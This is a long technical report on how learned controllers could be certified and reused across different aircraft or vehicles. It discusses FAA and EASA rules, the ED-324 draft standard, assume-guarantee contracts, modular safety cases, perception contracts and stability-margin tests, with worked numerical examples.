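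DO-178B has objectives meant to catch untested behaviour, but they become less effective when the program is a neural network. One objective is to check that the tests have exercised the program's whole structure. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace.

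The circular also may not apply to the module at all. It supplements DO-178B, and if an applicant proposes other means of showing compliance, the FAA decides whether the circular still applies. A learned controller would need other means for at least part of its evidence.

### What the letter says, and when it lapses

The FAA records its acceptance of a component in a letter to the developer, which it writes only after it has certified a product, or authorised a piece of equipment, that contains the component. Technical standard orders (TSOs) are a partial exception to the rule that the FAA approves only whole aircraft and engines. They let it authorise equipment such as a display before anyone has chosen the aircraft, but installing the equipment still requires separate approval. If the equipment is closely tied to the aircraft, the FAA typically waits to write the component's letter until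 it has approved the installation.

The acceptance letter identifies the exact version of the software, its level, limitations and known problems, and the computer it ran on. It refers to the developer's assumptions in enough detail for a later integrator to apply them, and summarises the extra work the first integrator had to do. It also states that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

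The second manufacturer mainly saves on document review. If the component is unchanged, stays within the letter's limitations and raises no new concerns about safety, installation or performance, the FAA can let the manufacturer reuse it without a second FAA review of the component's own data. The manufacturer still has to validate the assumptions, complete every row marked "partial" or "none", and look into the component's service record. Anyone buying the landing module would still have to test it in flight.

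The letter doesn't cover a modified version of the component, so the parties must analyse the effects of the change and have the component accepted again as part of a project. The changes the FAA wants analysed include those to gains, filters and limits. Under this rule, a supplier that lowered the gain K of the lane-keeping controller from 10 to 5 to suit a slower host would need a new letter. The FAA's examples of changes that could reduce safety include one that leaves less than 10% of the available time unused. If the landing module has 20 milliseconds for each command and an update raises its computing time from 15 to 19, the margin falls from 25% to 5%.

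Retraining a network changes many of its numbers at once, so a supplier that fine-tunes its module for each aircraft would be making a new component each time. The supplier could instead ship everyone the same network and rely on it to handle the differences between aircraft. This keeps the acceptance letter valid but makes the row on system requirements harder to complete. An integrator could also fine-tune the network itself, but if it does so without the developer's help, it becomes responsible for all the objectives that apply to the component.

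The circular is stricter than the car standards about what happens after sale. The developer must keep a list of everyone using the component, and the parties must agree on how to share problem reports. Integrators report in-service problems to both the developer and the authority that issued the letter. If the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition, on any system containing the component, the component may lose its reusable status. A bad landing in one manufacturer's aircraft could therefore affect the module's status for every other manufacturer using it.

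The developer may withhold its design and source code from customers, for example by placing them in escrow, but the authority must be able to inspect them. The circular predates learned components and does not cover training data. By the same reasoning, the authority would need access to the training data too, since the data serve much of the purpose of a written design.

### Accepting the computer, the program and the aircraft in stages

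Older aircraft had a separate computer for each function. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions each run as a hosted application on a shared platform of processors, networks and operating software. The industry guidance is DO-297, published in 2005. The FAA accepts it, with additions, through Advisory Circular 20-170, *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013).

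DO-297 divides acceptance into stages. The authority can accept a module of the platform, such as a processor with its operating system, then an application, then the platform and its applications working together, and finally the installation in the aircraft. The authority recognises each stage, typically with a letter or a stamped data sheet, and each stage counts towards the aircraft's certificate. Developers can then add an application without having the existing ones accepted again.

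This depends on partitioning, which stops one program from taking another's memory or processor time. Rushby also made partitioning one of his conditions for certifying software components modularly. Without it, a new entertainment or maintenance program could disturb an application that the authority had already accepted.

Manufacturers can reuse more than they can under Advisory Circular 20-148. They can reuse hardware as well as software, along with the results of environmental qualification tests, which show that equipment withstands conditions such as vibration and extreme temperatures. Separate provisions apply to a component that its developer has revised.

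A learned controller would fit this scheme as a hosted application. The FAA notes that IMA systems may run fly-by-wire flight controls, in which the pilot's stick moves the control surfaces through a computer, so the scheme already covers software that moves the aircraft. Acceptance at the application stage means that the application meets its defined requirements. The last stage addresses whether those requirements suit a particular aircraft.

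IMA makes the computer uniform, but the computer is only part of the body. Two aircraft can have the same platform and still differ in mass, wing and actuators. In the lane-keeping example, a shared platform would help standardize the delay τ but not the actuator strength b.

### A boundary around the learned part

The industry is writing a standard for machine learning, which Bezzecchi and colleagues compare with DO-297 because it inserts a layer between the aircraft system and the individual pieces of software and hardware. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are developing it through a joint committee that has existed since 2019. SAE calls the standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

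The new layer is the machine-learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines it as one or more trained models plus the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity for assurance. For the landing module, the constituent would be the network, the code that scales its inputs and the code that turns its outputs into commands. It would not include the cameras, the control surfaces or the rest of the aircraft.

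For the constituent, the developer must show that its requirements are correct and complete, that the training and test data are suitable, and that the trained model performs as required on unseen data. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls the planned work that gives confidence in this "learning assurance". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also expects applicants to quantify how far performance could fall on new inputs.

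The aircraft's safety assessment stays at system level, largely in its existing form. Engineers still begin with the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each failed, and assign each part an assurance level accordingly. They also decide which of the aircraft's operating conditions the learned part must handle. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) explains that the learned part's operational design domain (ODD) may equal the system's, exceed it to provide robustness, or cover only a portion that is feasible to learn. If the landing module's ODD leaves out strong crosswinds, the aircraft designer must provide another way to land in them or keep the aircraft on the ground.

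All of this fits a conditional claim fairly well, since the constituent has a boundary, requirements and a stated domain. But the method assumes that those requirements have already been set at the system level. A supplier without an aircraft would have to invent them, as a car supplier does for a safety element out of context.

### A helicopter's weight, estimated on two processors

Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, applied the draft standard to a real function. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their own weight, and crews rely on a cautious total for the airframe, fuel, people and cargo. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, trained a network to estimate the weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. The network reads 25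 snapshots of these parameters, taken twice a second. It is a virtual sensor and gives no commands, but the division of evidence would be similar for a controller.

The accuracy requirement, set at the constituent level, was an average error below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. The average error on 2,110 test samples was 1.9%. The time limit of one millisecond was set at the system level, because the model shares its computer with other tasks. The team measured the model's running time on two processors, but noted that a full certification project would need a worst-case analysis with margins for effects such as interference between processor cores.

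The most useful result for reuse concerns moving a model from the training computer to the aircraft's. Valot and colleagues required the installed model to give the same output as the trained one, down to the last bit. If it does, the accuracy measured in the laboratory also applies to the installed model. They tested nine combinations of processor, compiler, compiler setting and number format, and eight passed. In the ninth, the compiler merged multiplications and additions into single instructions, which changed the rounding. A stricter setting on the same compiler fixed this. This is why the second row of the landing module's table assumes the same compiler and settings.

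Exact replication allows evidence to be reused on a different computer, but not for a different type of helicopter. The network outputs a number from 0 to 1, which the software converts into kilograms using the helicopter's empty weight and maximum take-off weight. An integrator could enter a larger helicopter's two weights and immediately get plausible figures. However, the network would still be applying the relation between engine power and weight that it learned from the original helicopters, and a bit-for-bit comparison would not detect the problem.

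The team also planned to check the inputs with a set of rules, which tests whether they lie inside the ODD, and a second learned model, which looks for unfamiliar combinations of values. The paper leaves out the second model because it uses unsupervised learning (learning from data without labelled answers), which the draft standard doesn't cover. But a change of helicopter could produce an unfamiliar combination of values even if each value is normal on its own.

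### The rules in late 2026

None of the aviation rules specific to machine learning is final. The committee had aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Comments closed in March, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

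EASA classifies AI by the role left to people. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI works with them, and Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the November proposal, which stops at Level 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning, but concept papers are technical guidance, not rules.

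| Document | Status | Learning methods | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Draft | Supervised learning, with the model fixed after training | Software level C or below |
| EASA's first proposal | Awaiting responses to comments | Supervised and unsupervised learning | AI Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's concept paper, third issue | Draft for consultation | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds AI Level 3 |
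| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024, without detailed rules | Models fixed after training come first | Starts with less critical functions |

Most of this does not apply to the landing module. A failure close to the ground could destroy the aircraft, so the module would be level A or B, and the SAE International and EUROCAE presentation rules out using the standard above level C. With no pilot on board, the module would probably count as Level 3, which is excluded. The first issue of ED-324 would also exclude the module if the supplier had trained it by reinforcement learning, as developers often do with controllers. The supplier could avoid that exclusion by training the network to imitate recorded landings, which is supervised learning, but the other two would remain. EUROCAE plans to publish a report in June 2027 on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard.

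The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its first example, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, where an error has only minor effects and the pilot makes the decision. The company submitted the network's design, its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of showing compliance, which applies to several technical standard orders. The case is a precedent for approving equipment that contains a neural network, though this network only gives advice.

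The two authorities also look for different evidence. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses on how developers build a model and includes too little on evaluating the model they install. It expects measurements of the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The FAA's emphasis seems better for a controller sold to many manufacturers, because the quality of the training process doesn't depend on which aircraft uses the controller, but a gap in the data can show that a particular aircraft lies outside what the network has learned.

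Neither authority assumes that approval carries over to a new host. EASA's guidance requires an analysis of which objectives to reassess when the computer or software running the model changes. A network also does not get a less demanding assurance level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

### Pilots need a type rating

Aviation has long moved one kind of controller, the human pilot, between aircraft. A pilot's licence covers general skills and knowledge, such as navigation, weather and the rules of the air. To command a large aircraft, the pilot also needs a type rating for that type. The United States requires one for aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 12,500 pounds (about 5,700 kg) and for all turbojets. The pilot trains on the type, usually in a simulator that behaves like it, and then passes a practical test.

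The licence resembles a supplier's reusable evidence, and the type rating resembles the integrator's work. Regulators let some ratings cover several variants of an aircraft. For example, one rating covers the Airbus A320 and its shorter and longer versions because their cockpits and handling are similar. Regulators can misjudge this similarity, as they did when they let pilots of earlier Boeing 737s move to the 737 MAX without simulator training on its new flight-control software.

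A few hours of testing is enough for a pilot partly because examiners know how people learn. Someone who handles an engine failure well in the simulator will probably cope with a slightly different one in the air. Examiners have no such basis for trusting a neural network, so a type rating for a learned controller would need far more testing than a pilot's does. However, the supplier could run those tests once for all identical copies of the network in aircraft of the same type, instead of testing each copy as examiners test each pilot.

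## Contracts: what the controller assumes and what it guarantees

Car suppliers put their assumptions in a safety manual, and developers of reusable aviation software list theirs beside each objective. Both mostly write in ordinary prose, which another company has to interpret. An assume-guarantee contract is more exact. It pairs a condition on the component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component, so engineers can calculate what follows when they connect two components or replace one.

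The idea comes from computer science. According to *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026), Amir Pnueli devised it for checking systems piece by piece. A component is open, meaning its behaviour depends on what it is connected to, so any guarantee about it has to mention its surroundings.

### A contract for the lane-keeping controller

Mazo, Compton and colleagues (2024), in *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures*, give the usual definitions. A behaviour is one complete history of what passes between a component and its surroundings, such as a particular sequence of images and commands. A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. The assumption A contains the behaviours in which the surroundings do what the supplier expects. The guarantee G contains those in which the result is acceptable. A component M is the set of behaviours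 it allows, and it satisfies the contract if

A ∩ M ⊆ G

The contract requires the guarantee to hold whenever the assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the component can do anything without breaking the contract.

For the lane-keeping controller with gain K = 10, the supplier could write:

- **Assumption:** the body obeys x′ = b·u, and b·τ is at most 0.12 seconds.
- **Guarantee:** the loop is stable, so the distance from the middle of the lane dies away to zero.

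The loop becomes unstable only at 0.157 seconds, so the supplier has left a margin of about a quarter of the range. The margin is useful because integrators' measurements have errors and because the swings fade slowly near the limit. At 0.12 seconds, each full cycle is about 44% the size of the last, but at 0.15 seconds it is about 88%.

Suppose the van has an actuator strength b of 0.8 and a delay τ of 0.14 seconds. The product is 0.112, so the van meets the assumption and its maker can rely on the guarantee. The bus has a strength of 1.5 and a delay of 0.09 seconds, which gives 0.135, so it fails. Its maker can't rely on the supplier's guarantee and must either do its own analysis or cut the delay to 0.08 seconds. The loop in the bus would still be stable, because 0.135 is below the stability limit of 0.157, so failing the assumption doesn't show that the bus is unsafe.

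### When one controller can replace another

If the supplier brings out a new version, the van maker will want to know whether it can install it without reopening the safety case. The test is called refinement. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when its assumption is weaker and its guarantee is stronger:

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

A component that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original one. Any host that meets A also meets the weaker assumption A′, so the component guarantees G′, which is at least as strong as G.

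A version with K = 5 is stable up to a b·τ of 0.314 seconds, so the supplier could safely raise the limit in the assumption to 0.24 seconds. This contract refines the original, so the new version can replace the old one in every host that qualified. A version with K = 15 needs a stricter limit, say 0.08 seconds, and its contract does not refine the original. In the van, this version's b·K·τ would be 1.68, which is above π/2, so the loop would be unstable.

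Refinement preserves only the properties stated in the guarantee. In a steady crosswind that pushes the van sideways at 0.8 metres per second, the original controller settles 0.1 metres from the middle of the lane. The version with K = 5 pushes back half as hard and settles at 0.2 metres. If the van maker had relied on the smaller figure, the replacement could cause problems even though it passed the test. The test would have caught this only if the supplier had included the crosswind in the original guarantee.

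### Connecting components, and arguing in a circle

The van's sensing and steering can have a contract too. Suppose the van's maker guarantees that b·τ is at most 0.11 seconds as long as the load on the on-board computer stays below 70%. The controller assumes that b·τ is at most 0.12 seconds, so the maker's guarantee satisfies that assumption. The combined system then assumes only that the computer's load stays below 70%.

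The general rule for composing two contracts, as Mazo and colleagues give it, is

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

The combined guarantee is that both components' guarantees hold. The combined assumption requires the surroundings to meet both assumptions, except in behaviours where one of the guarantees fails. Those behaviours cannot happen while both components satisfy their contracts, so the surroundings don't have to prevent them. The rule requires each contract to be in "saturated" form, in which the guarantee G also includes every behaviour that breaks the assumption A.

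Contracts can also connect layers of control. In many robots, a top layer decides which places to visit, a middle layer plans a path as a series of points, and a bottom layer drives the motors. Mazo and colleagues write a contract for each layer, so that a designer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Because the layers describe motion differently, the contracts include rules for translating between them. One rule maps a list of planned points to the set of all continuous paths that stay within a distance δ of the straight lines joining them. If the host's motor control keeps the robot within δ of those lines, the planner only has to keep the lines more than δ from every obstacle, whichever motors the host has.

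*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) applies the same approach to learned policies for mixed teams of robots. Engineers can train a policy for each subtask separately and reuse it under different higher-level contracts.

Combining components is risky when each one's guarantee depends on the other's. Suppose the controller shares the van's computer, and its replanning takes little computing time while the loop is stable but a great deal when the van swings about. The controller's supplier can show that the load stays below 70% if b·τ is at most 0.12, and the van's maker can show that b·τ is at most 0.11 if the load stays below 70%. These guarantees don't ensure that either condition holds, because "if P then Q" and "if Q then P" are both true when P and Q are both false. For example, if the computer restarts under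 a load of 90%, the delay doubles, the van begins to swing, and the replanning keeps the load at 90%, so neither condition holds.

Rushby warns that this kind of reasoning can be unsound, and points to a rule by Kenneth McMillan that fixes it. Under the rule, engineers must show that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each holds at any later moment if the other has held up to the moment before, so neither can be the first to fail. For the van, they would have to show that the load is below 70% every time the computer starts. Rushby used PVS, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, to check that McMillan's rule is sound.

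### Guarantees for components that have failed

These rules verify components that work. Since certification also covers failures, Rushby adds conditions for using contracts there.

Contracts depend on partitioning, which avionics rules already require for shared computers. A faulty program can then affect another only by sending wrong data or doing its own job badly. Something outside the programs has to enforce the partitions, because a failed program may not stay within its limits.

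Each component also needs separate guarantees for normal and abnormal conditions. An aircraft's thrust reverser may use data from the engine controller, but it checks that the data are recent and intact and does something safe if they are not. So the reverser has a full guarantee for when the engine controller works and a reduced one for when it doesn't. The engine controller also needs a reduced guarantee, which it can still meet after a failure if it has parts that fail independently, such as a mechanical backup that shuts the engine down.

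Rushby's remaining condition, controlled failure, prevents a domino effect. Engineers arrange the guarantees in levels, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for worse conditions, and grade internal faults in the same way. If a component's own faults are no worse than level i, and every component it deals with delivers level i or better, then it must also deliver level i or better. For the driving module, the levels might look like this:

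| Level | What the host delivers | What the controller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fresh images from all cameras | Driving at up to 50 km/h |
| 1 | Images from the front camera only | Driving at up to 20 km/h, with no lane changes |
| 2 | No images | A straight stop at a fixed rate of braking |

Suppose one side camera fails and the controller compensates by requesting front images twice as often. The extra traffic overloads the vehicle's network, the front images stop too, and the van makes an emergency stop on a busy road. Each component's reaction to the other was reasonable, but a level 1 fault has produced a level 2 result, which the rule forbids.

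Rushby gives the example of a protocol in which the sender waits for an acknowledgement to make sure that data arrive. If the receiver has failed, the sender waits forever, so one failure causes another. He recommends that no component should let another control its progress. A driving module built this way would wait a fixed time for an image, then treat it as missing.

Two difficulties remain for an AI controller. Partitioning separates programs but not physical effects, so it cannot stop hard braking from tilting a camera towards the road. The levels also require the controller to determine which level it is in. A host can report a missing image, but it cannot easily report that a clear image shows something the network will misread.

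### Safety cases in modules

Many conditions that matter to safety are hard to express as sets of behaviours. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, applied contracts to the safety case itself. Kelly was concerned with aircraft whose functions share computers, which have so many possible configurations that writing a safety case for each is far too expensive.

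In Kelly's scheme, each module of the argument has an interface that lists the claims the module establishes, the evidence it uses, and the context it assumes, such as how often and for how long the equipment will operate. The interface also lists the claims that still need support and anything the module borrows from other named modules. Two modules fit together if one establishes a claim the other needs and their evidence and context are consistent. Suppose a supplier argues that its driving module detects pedestrians well enough in daytime driving. The van maker needs that claim, but its own argument is about deliveries until ten at night. The maker can't join the two arguments because their contexts are inconsistent.

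The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of British-based aerospace companies, tried the method on a real aircraft. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report on the trial, which the UK Ministry of Defence funded, in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*. The companies wanted to reduce the cost of upgrades. They had found that for many changes, recertifying the system cost at least as much as the original certification, because the cost depended on the size of the system rather than the size of the change.

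The group wrote a modular safety case for the aircraft's mission computer software while the project team wrote a conventional one, so the project didn't depend on the experiment. For each piece of software, engineers recorded what it guaranteed and the conditions that guarantee depended on. They linked the pieces in a chain, with the guarantees of one supporting the conditions the next depended on.

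At first, a module that relied on another cited a claim in it directly, so any change to the supporting module forced a change in the relying one. The group then put a contract between the two, so that engineers could update the contract instead of the relying module. They also chose the module boundaries based on the changes they expected during the aircraft's life.

A supplier in this scheme argues only that its part has certain guaranteed properties, and lists the dependencies that somebody else must satisfy, without having to know who. Fenn and colleagues note that such modules often contain no safety claims, and that the safety argument exists only once the integrator has joined the modules.

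The trial showed that a team can build a modular safety case for a real avionics system, but not that upgrades become cheaper, because the process for certifying changes was still immature. It covered only software, and engineers identified the dependencies by hand. Fenn and colleagues thought this adequate for the level of assurance required, but said riskier systems would need a more formal method.

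### Strong and weak contracts for a wheel loader

A component built for many machines usually has some properties that every buyer needs and others that matter only to a few. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues therefore divide contracts into strong and weak in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. Every host must meet the assumptions of a strong contract. A weak contract adds further assumptions and a further guarantee, and an integrator who doesn't need that guarantee can ignore the weak contract.

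One example is a controller that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader to a stored position. It was developed as a safety element out of context (SEooC) and then fitted to two machines. One is a giant loader that works on closed construction sites and takes about 10 seconds to raise its arm under full load. The other is a small loader that often works in public places and has an arm that moves twice as fast.

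Under one strong contract, the host must set a speed limit of at most 20 km/h, and the controller switches itself off if the vehicle exceeds it. The team chose 20 km/h for the giant loader and 10 km/h for the small one. Another strong contract covers hydraulic fluid leaks, which can form a flammable mist. A leak slows the arm, so the controller aborts any movement that takes too long. The host must set the time limit between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's normal raising time, which is 10 to 12 seconds for the giant loader and 5 to 6 seconds for the small one. With the giant loader's setting, the small loader's arm could run for twice its normal time before the controller reacted.

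A weak contract covers accuracy. If the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the hydraulics are accurate to 0.01, and the stored position has not changed, then the arm stops within 0.04 radians of the right place. At the end of a three-metre arm, that is about 12 centimetres. The small loader meets these assumptions because it has a better sensor and a code that detects errors in the stored position. The giant loader does not meet them, but its tasks don't need that precision and its site is closed, so the team did not treat the accuracy requirement as safety-relevant there.

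This division suits the driving module and the bus. The supplier could offer a strong contract guaranteeing that the module never requests more braking than the host allows, and a weak contract guaranteeing that the module detects pedestrians at 30 metres if the camera is between 1.4 and 1.8 metres high. The bus maker could then see which guarantee no longer applied. However, the bus needs pedestrian detection, whereas the giant loader did not need the accuracy it lost, so the bus maker would have to obtain that guarantee another way.

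### Images and instructions have no short list of assumptions

The arm controller reads an angle, a speed and a few other signals, and its engineers can write a permitted range for each. A controller that works from camera images has no comparable list of ranges. Even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. Almost all are meaningless noise, and nobody knows how to write a condition on the pixels that selects the street images in which the network will find every pedestrian.

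A supplier also cannot list every way a user might phrase a request. A robot may handle "put the cup on the shelf" correctly and fail on "the cup goes up there". A contract could assume "clear images" or "ordinary instructions", but an integrator can't measure these the way it measures b and τ.

Researchers have avoided part of this problem by writing the contract about the network's output. A perception network may receive millions of pixels, but it often produces only a few numbers, such as a distance and an angle. Engineers understand how the rest of the machine uses those numbers.

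### Computing what the network has to get right

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the network out and calculate what the rest of the system needs from it. Their example is TaxiNet, a network that uses pictures of an airport taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. Simple steering logic then turns the plane left or right or keeps it straight. The plane must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line or point more than 35 degrees away from it.

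The calculation has four steps:

1. Engineers model the steering logic and the plane's motion as a finite set of states, for instance with three bands of position and three of heading.
2. They check that the plane is safe when every estimate is correct, which finds errors unrelated to perception.
3. They let the estimates take any value, mark the states where the plane breaks a requirement, and work backwards to find the estimates that lead there.
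4. They forbid those estimates. What remains is the weakest assumption: the plane is safe exactly when the network's outputs satisfy it.

This relies on a non-circular rule. If the steering and motion are safe under the assumption, and the camera and network satisfy the assumption unconditionally, then the whole system is safe.

The computed assumptions are much smaller than the model of steering and motion. With three bands of position, the model has 99 states, and the version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates has 7. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. A laptop took 82 seconds to compute this larger assumption.

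The network is also allowed some mistakes. If the plane is well to the right of the centre line and pointing further right, the network's estimate of the position or heading may be wrong, as long as it still makes the steering logic turn left. Ordinary accuracy tests would count such an estimate as an error, although it does not affect safety.

Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, because that would require a mathematical model of the network, the camera and every lighting condition. They propose using the assumption in tests, or as a monitor that aborts the operation when the network's outputs break it. Within the model, the monitor keeps the plane safe but may not let it taxi for long. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, the team found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as taxiing continues, though more slowly for the more accurate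 of two networks. This is because, in their published model, when the plane is in the left-hand band, the network places it in the middle band 68% of the time.

The method is useful when one network will serve several aircraft, because the assumption depends on the steering and motion but not on any images. An integrator with a heavier aircraft can compute a new assumption from a new model of the steering and motion, but still has to check whether the network satisfies it.

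### Contracts fitted to data

A perception contract describes how wrong a network may be in each situation. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map M that gives, for each true state x of the machine, a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** the network's actual estimates lie in M(x), throughout a stated range of conditions.
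- **Correctness:** the machine meets its requirement whichever permitted estimates it receives.

A larger set of allowed errors makes conformance easier but correctness harder, because the machine must tolerate bigger errors. The algorithm searches for a balance by sampling the network's errors, fitting a set to them, and calculating everywhere the machine could go. If the machine could leave the safe region, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions and tries again.

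The number of samples follows from a standard formula in statistics:

n = −ln(δ) / 2ε²

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true rates of conformance, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding that gap. For a gap of 1 percentage point and a chance of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives about 34,500 samples.

The team applied the method to two simulated aircraft. In AutoLand, a plane approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away, using a network that finds runway landmarks in camera images. In DroneRace, a drone estimates its position from images while flying through a series of gates.

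| | AutoLand | DroneRace |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe runs inside the accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs outside them | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

For AutoLand, the algorithm rejected some nearly normal daylight conditions because glare from a low sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its landmarks. It accepted some dimmer conditions in which the same sun helped. An operational design domain (ODD) that specified only daylight would have included the dangerous conditions and might have excluded these dimmer, safe ones.

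The results are weaker than a proof. The safety theorem requires complete conformance, but about one in 13 AutoLand estimates and more than one in four drone estimates fell outside the contract. The simulated runs are reassuring but few. A system that failed one landing in ten would still have about a 4% chance of completing 30 in a row. Simulation can also miss problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot for catching space debris with 20 formal requirements. Some appeared to hold in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed exposed limitations of the hardware.

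Li and colleagues point out that the contract holds only if conditions in use follow the same statistical distribution as the samples. A new camera position would violate this assumption, even on the same runway. But the two conditions help an integrator see what to redo. If the new aircraft has the same camera arrangement but different dynamics, the errors measured for the contract may still apply, in which case the integrator can recalculate correctness without new images. If the camera moves, the integrator also needs new data.

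A single limit on error for all situations has to cover the worst one, which makes the machine look less safe than it is, so later work lets the limit vary with the machine's state. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) obtained tighter safety guarantees this way in a standard test problem, a car climbing out of a valley. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) divides the states into regions automatically to get the tightest limits.

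A contract can also help while the machine is running, when the true state is unknown. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the contract in reverse to find which true states could have produced the network's estimate. The machine then acts on the most dangerous of them. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in a safety violation without this correction, the method kept the car safe in 33 and lengthened the corrected journeys by only 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the contract, which they had learned from data, did not fully match the network's real errors.

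### Matching the meaning as well as the format

All of these contracts rely on each exchanged value having the same definition in the controller and the host. Suppose a driving module reports that an obstacle is 12 metres ahead, measured from the rear axle, and guarantees that the figure is accurate to half a metre. The host's braking software expects a distance in metres, measured from the front bumper. On a city bus, the bumper can be more than 8 metres ahead of the rear axle, so the real gap could be less than 4 metres. Yet the number has the right type, unit and range, and the module has met its guarantee.

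In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue that an interface must preserve meaning as well as format. Its specification should cover units, coordinate systems, how long a value is valid, how the component reports uncertainty, where the information came from, and what happens when the component cannot determine an answer. For example, a perception module that outputs "pedestrian" should also supply the evidence, the place and time, the uncertainty, and the conditions in which the classification is reliable.

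Information can also lose meaning as it passes between components. If software converts a 60% chance of a pedestrian into a plain "yes" or "no", the planner may receive a correctly formatted answer without the uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues treat every such conversion as something to verify. Their paper proposes a research programme but does not test it. It describes contracts for learned components as records of what engineers expect, which are not formal guarantees by themselves.

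The agenda also requires more than refinement when a learned component is replaced. Engineers may be able to avoid verifying the whole system again if the new component meets the same contracts, interface obligations and conditions on conversions. A replacement network could detect more pedestrians than the old one and still fail this test. If detections with a confidence of 0.8 used to be right 80% of the time and are now right 60% of the time, a host that brakes only above 0.8 will treat the two networks' answers alike, even though the new network's are less reliable at the same confidence.

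## Evidence that can be gathered before the body is known

A supplier that offers a contract needs evidence that its controller fulfils it and must collect most of that evidence before it has a buyer. It can calculate stability margins, prove properties mathematically, count failures, or run the controller on a test bench. These methods differ in how much the supplier must know about the body.

### Stability margins and the distance between machines

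The lane-keeping controller has an exact limit, b·τ below 0.157 seconds, because its equation is simple enough to solve. Control engineers have a more general test for linear machines, in which doubling the command doubles the response. It uses two numbers, each between 0 and 1. The stability margin belongs to a controller on a particular machine, and measures how much the machine could change before the loop might become unstable. The ν-gap (pronounced "nu-gap"), which Glenn Vinnicombe introduced in 1993, measures how different two machines are from the point of view of feedback. The rule connecting them is:

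if δ(P, P′) < m(P, C), then C also stabilises P′

Here C is the controller, P is the machine the supplier used, P′ is the new machine, m is the margin and δ is the ν-gap. *The new ν-metric induces the classical gap topology* (2010) states the rule in nearly this form. For machines with one command and one measurement, the ν-gap is

δ(P, P′) = max over ω of |P − P′| / (√(1 + |P|²) · √(1 + |P′|²))

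where P and P′ are the two machines' responses to a command that oscillates at speed ω. (If a further technical condition fails, the ν-gap is set to 1.) The denominator reduces the weight of differences at frequencies where both machines respond very strongly, because feedback largely evens those out.

In the original host, with b = 1 and τ = 0.1 seconds, the lane-keeping controller has a margin of about 0.18. For two hosts that differ only in actuator strength, the distance formula simplifies to |b − b′| / (b + b′). The host with the stronger actuator, b = 2, is 0.33 away from the original. This exceeds the margin, so the rule does not guarantee stability, and the loop is unstable in that host. The rule guarantees stability for strengths from 1 up to about 1.45, though the loop actually remains stable up to 1.57.

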